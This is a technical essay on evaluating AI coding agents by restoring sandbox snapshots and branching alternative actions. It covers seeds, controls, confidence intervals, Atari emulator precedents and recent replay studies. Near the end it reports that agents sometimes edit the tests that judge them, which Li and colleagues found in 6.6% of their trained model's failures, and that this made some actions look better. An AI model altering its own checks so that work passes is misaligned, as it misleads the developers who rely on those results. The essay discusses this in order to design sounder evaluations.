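### Four premises, tested on turn eleven

Comparing two branches measures the effect of choosing one action over the other only if the saved state is complete, the transcript matches that state, the branches don't affect each other, and the outside world responds the same way to both actions.

*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) defines a state as complete if the same actions from it always lead to the same later states or, in a partly random environment, to the same probabilities of later states. In the example, an image from `docker commit` fails this test because it lacks the running server. Both branches start without the server, but the upgrade includes restarting it, which fixes the problem by accident. In the branch that edits `app.py`, the agent may spend several turns finding out why the server is missing, which would make the upgrade look better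 than it was.

A state can also pass careful checks and still be incomplete. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated applications, once with the random-number generator seeded at the start and once with it reset before every interaction. For one run with 20 login calls, both replays matched the original's printed outputs, database changes and test results. But the first replay had produced 20 different login tokens, while the second had produced the same token every time. After each replay, Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out and then tried to change a playlist using the earliest token. This worked after the first replay but failed after the second, because logging out had revoked that token.

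The transcript must end at the same point as the sandbox snapshot, with no hints added. A note that an earlier upgrade failed is useful in a search, but an agent that has read it starts from a different state s. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn about correcting an error in the transcript while leaving its damage in the sandbox, because the agent could never have reached that combination by itself.

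Branches can interfere with each other through remote state, such as ticket 42, or through the host they share. For example, if the upgrade compiles part of the package and keeps the processor busy for a minute, a test in a neighbouring branch may time out. The developer would then blame the edit for the failure.

The outside world can change between branches too. If the developer runs all the upgrades on Monday and all the edits on Tuesday, a new package release or an update to a hosted model would look like an effect of the action. Alternating the two actions spreads such changes evenly between them. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by freezing the package index and answering web requests from a recording. A different action may well lead to a request that isn't in the recording. Li and colleagues treat such a mismatch as an error and exclude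 the task.

### What Atari researchers saved and left out

Atari games offer a small and precise version of the same problem. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) presented an emulator for testing game-playing programs. Its save command stores the console's memory, registers and address counters, so that a planning program can try a move, go back and try another. The memory alone doesn't always capture the full state. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* points out that a paddle controller has state of its own outside the console. The emulator's full saved state includes the frame number, so a program that compares these states will treat identical positions reached at frames 5 and 6 as different.

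Randomness was harder to handle. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator sometimes repeat the player's previous action instead of taking the new one. The probability of a repeat is usually 25%, according to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). The emulator's interface lets a program copy a state with or without the random-number generator that decides when to repeat an action.

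Suppose a player wants to jump at frame 500, but the next random draw will make the emulator repeat the previous action. If the saved state includes the random number generator, the jump fails in every branch. A planner can discover this by trial and avoid jumping at that moment, but an ordinary player couldn't know to do so. If the saved state leaves the generator out, each branch makes a new draw and the jump fails about a quarter of the time. Saving the generator is therefore right for reproducing a run, but not for judging whether jumping is a good idea. The developer faces the same choice with the random numbers in the web server's memory, and can get new draws by reseeding the server in each branch.

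Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, is an exploration method based on returning to saved game states. This kind of search finds paths that can succeed, but some of them succeed only by luck, so a second phase trains a policy to reach the same goals when the game is random. Graviet and Shah built a version for coding sandboxes in which the new agent gets no transcript. This breaks the second premise above, so their branches don't show how the original agent would have continued.

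### Why one branch per action is not enough

Two branches can take the same action after a perfect restore and still end differently, because the model normally samples its responses at random. The server's threads may also run in a different order, and a slow network reply may push a command past its time limit.

Suppose the edit leads to success 70% of the time and the upgrade 40%. With one branch for each, there is a 42% chance that only the edit succeeds, a 46% chance that both have the same result, and a 12% chance that only the upgrade succeeds.

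The developer therefore runs 20 branches for each action. The edit succeeds in 14 and the upgrade in 8, a difference of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary if the developer repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = √0.0225 = 0.15

A rough 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.01 to 0.59. The edit is probably better, but the advantage could be negligible or very large. Because the formula is approximate for so few branches, Fisher's exact test is a useful check. It gives a p-value of 0.11, so a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine if the actions were equally good. Halving the width of the interval would take about 80 branches per action.

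Training can use fewer branches per state because it averages over many states. Li and colleagues choose up to four steps in each training run, restore the sandbox, and let the model take one different action and continue. The original action scores 1 if the original run passed and the branch failed, and −1 if the original run failed and the branch passed. Training as a whole can include about 96,000 of these branches. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting model solved 41.7% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for a model given ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware.

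Those results support using the method for training, but Li and colleagues say that a single pair of continuations doesn't establish what an individual action contributed. In a sample of 20,000 branches, 12% also began with an invalid alternative action, and doing better than that is little evidence that the original action was good.

### Repeating the original action

The developer should compare the edit with new branches that repeat the upgrade, not with the original failed run. People investigate runs because they failed, and some of those failures were bad luck, so a new branch might succeed even without the edit.

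In the benchmark from *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a model reads a failed run by an agent working in the simulated back office of an online shop. The model chooses one step and writes a replacement action for it. The harness rebuilds the state before that step and lets the original agent continue five times with the replacement action and five times with its own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

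When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and kept the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, although every original run had failed. These random choices diagnosed nothing and scored −0.6 points with the control, but without it they would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points and a raw success rate of 55.8%.

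The control has to start from the same step as the replacement, because the agent's chance of recovering varies along the run. In one example, most models corrected an email at step 43, and all or nearly all of the continuations then succeeded, compared with one in five when the agent sent its original email. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three out of five with the original refund. Five continuations give only a rough estimate, but without the control, the success rate would not have suggested that this change might do harm.

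In a related control, the developer gives both arms the same action and analyses them as if the actions were different. With 20 branches per arm and a success rate near 50%, the two rates should differ by less than about 0.31 in 95% of such tests. A larger gap would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as one arm always running second and using packages that the first arm has downloaded.

This control can't detect a fault that affects both arms equally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found such a fault in their own snapshots of a benchmark whose tools fail at random. They tested 24 states, using a fixed program in place of a model. For every state, five copies of the snapshot had identical hashes and behaved identically when started with the same seed. But the copies behaved differently from the uninterrupted run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed.

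The snapshots hadn't recorded the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference. Rebuilding the state by replay also worked, because replay draws the same random numbers and so reaches the same position. The final grade never changed, so comparing grades alone would have missed the fault. Finding it requires continuing a restored copy without any change and comparing it with the original run.

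### When shared seeds help

A different position in the random sequence does little harm if the developer only wants average success rates, because new random draws are as good as the original ones. It is worse if all 40 branches inherit the same position. They may all encounter the same tool failures, so the experiment would test both actions under only one sequence of events.

The developer can instead share seeds in pairs. The first edit and the first upgrade both use seed 1, the next two use seed 2, and so on. If X and Y are the results of the two branches in a pair, then

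Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive when the same luck tends to help or hurt both branches, which makes the comparison more precise. If the covariance is zero, sharing seeds doesn't improve precision. Suppose the edit also succeeded in all eight pairs where the upgrade did. The edit then wins six pairs and the other 14 are ties. The difference is still 0.30, but the standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the rough interval narrows to 0.10 to 0.50.

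The shared random numbers must also serve the same purpose in both branches. If the upgrade branch makes one extra tool call, that call uses up a number, and every later call gets a number that the other branch uses for something else. Giving each tool its own random number generator limits this problem. Jaineet Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that randomness is much harder to share in the model's own responses, because the two transcripts differ after the first action.

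A hosted model may return a different response even when the transcript is the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a model server they controlled, the responses matched for all 34 calls.

### Which studies restored a real environment?

Several recent methods branch from the middle of a run to assign credit, which means working out how much each action contributed to the result. Others use branches to locate the cause of a failure. They rebuild the earlier state in quite different ways:

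| Study | What changes at the branch point | How the earlier state comes back | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | The model draws its next steps again | From the transcript alone | Search engines |
| Li and colleagues | One action | Sandbox snapshot | Real code repositories |
| Liu and colleagues | One turn, usually written with feedback from failed tests | Disk snapshot and matching transcript | Real coding tasks |
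| Canale and Soulis | One action | Replay, with every output checked | Simulated shop |
| Shah | One step, drawn again or replaced | Replay of recorded actions | Simulated tools |

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Tree-GRPO, which picks its branch points at random. A run and its branches form a tree, and each branch gets credit for doing better than the average of its own tree and better than the average of all the trees. Tree-GRPO could branch from the transcript alone because the agents only used search engines, and searches left no changes to undo. Some of the tests used a live web search service, whose results could differ between branches.

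Tree-GRPO also shows that too few branches can make training collapse. Comparing branches only within their own tree failed with three results per tree but worked with seven, and adding the comparison across trees improved the seven-result training further.

Li and colleagues restore actual coding sandboxes and filter their tasks first. They run each task's reference solution three times with different seeds and a shuffled test order, and keep the task only if every test gives the same result each time. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. The filter checks only the reference solution, so a test could still give inconsistent results on code an agent writes.

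SPROUT, by Liu and colleagues, also restores real files, but in its search for solutions the model has seen the test results when it writes a branch's first turn. A success shows that the task was still solvable from that turn, but not how often the original agent would have solved it without the test feedback.

Methods that look for the cause of a failure must account for changes in later steps. If an agent makes its decisive mistake at step 8, resampling from step 3 also gives it another chance at step 8, so step 3 may appear to matter even if it was irrelevant. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the success rate. This rule correctly identified the step in a small artificial example where Shah had planted the cause. Such examples are useful for checking the calculation, but they are much simpler than a real agent's run.

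*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and reruns the later steps to see whether the run then succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it predicts those steps when it cannot run them. A predicted result depends on the predictor, so it is weaker evidence than a run in a real sandbox. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reviewed several such methods, including *CausalFlow* and Shah's, and found no reported figure for how often any method's restored runs agreed with the original.

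Even so, running a branch is better than asking a model to identify the mistake from the transcript. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of older benchmarks in which always naming the last step as the mistake matched the official answer 67% to 96% of the time. In their own benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to change and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

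### One state, one policy and one judge

If the edit does better than the upgrade when both start from turn ten, the result holds for that state and policy but may not hold for others. Another run may reach turn ten with different files. A stronger model may notice that the upgrade broke the application and repair it, making the outcomes of the two actions almost equal.

Much depends on the agent. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger one, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but only three of its 210 first attempts led to failures that it repeated in further tries. Even in those three cases, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time when it continued from an early step with its original action. These failures were mostly bad luck, so no single decision caused them.

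Changing one step can repair a run even if the trouble began at an earlier one. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can repair the run. Either fix is enough for a developer who wants a working application, but explaining why the agent went wrong also requires evidence about step 5.

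Each branch also needs a judge to decide whether it succeeded. If the application's tests only check that the server answers, a branch in which the agent has broken the request counter will pass. Agents can also change the tests themselves. Li and colleagues found this in 6.6% of their trained model's failures, which counted as failures only because a separate check looked for changed test files. Without that check, an action that gave the agent more opportunity to alter the tests could have looked like the better choice. Using a language model as the judge adds further errors, and Shah recommends fixed rules for any result people intend to rely on.
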